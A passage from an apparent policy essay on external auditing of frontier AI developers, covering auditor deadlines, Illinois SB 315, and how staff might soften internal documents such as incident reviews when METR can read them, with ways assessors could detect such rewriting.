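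Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

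Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework will be easy to pass if the framework is vague. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor would first have had to decide what counted as working independently for a "long period".

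### Internal documents with an outside reader

Staff who know that METR may read a document have some of the same reasons to polish it that system card writers have. An engineer might soften a worried sentence in an incident review, or phone a colleague instead of writing. Because Anthropic can redact legally privileged material, staff might also be tempted to involve a lawyer in a sensitive discussion partly to keep it out of METR's report.

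No study has measured whether this happens at AI companies. The August risk report is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might have passed a factor of two, even though METR had been reviewing its risk reports for months. The writers may have been more guarded toward the public than toward an outside expert bound by confidentiality. If so, assessors will get franker documents when they can read more than they can publish, but this limits the transparency that Cotra wants.

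Runbooks are hard to polish for assessors, because a team that removes an embarrassing but necessary step will have a longer outage the next time it needs that step. Automatic logs are even harder to polish, provided that nobody can edit them or narrow what they record. Incident reviews, staff surveys and chat messages are the easiest, because an engineer can leave out a doubt without breaking anything.

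Assessors could look for rewriting by comparing similar incident reviews from before and after their assessment began. METR, whose assessment at Anthropic began on August 12, 2026, could count how many reviews from each period mention an unresolved problem or record a disagreement. A drop wouldn't prove that staff had become less candid, since the company might have fixed some of its problems, so METR could then check a sample of the later reviews against the logs to see what the writers had left out.
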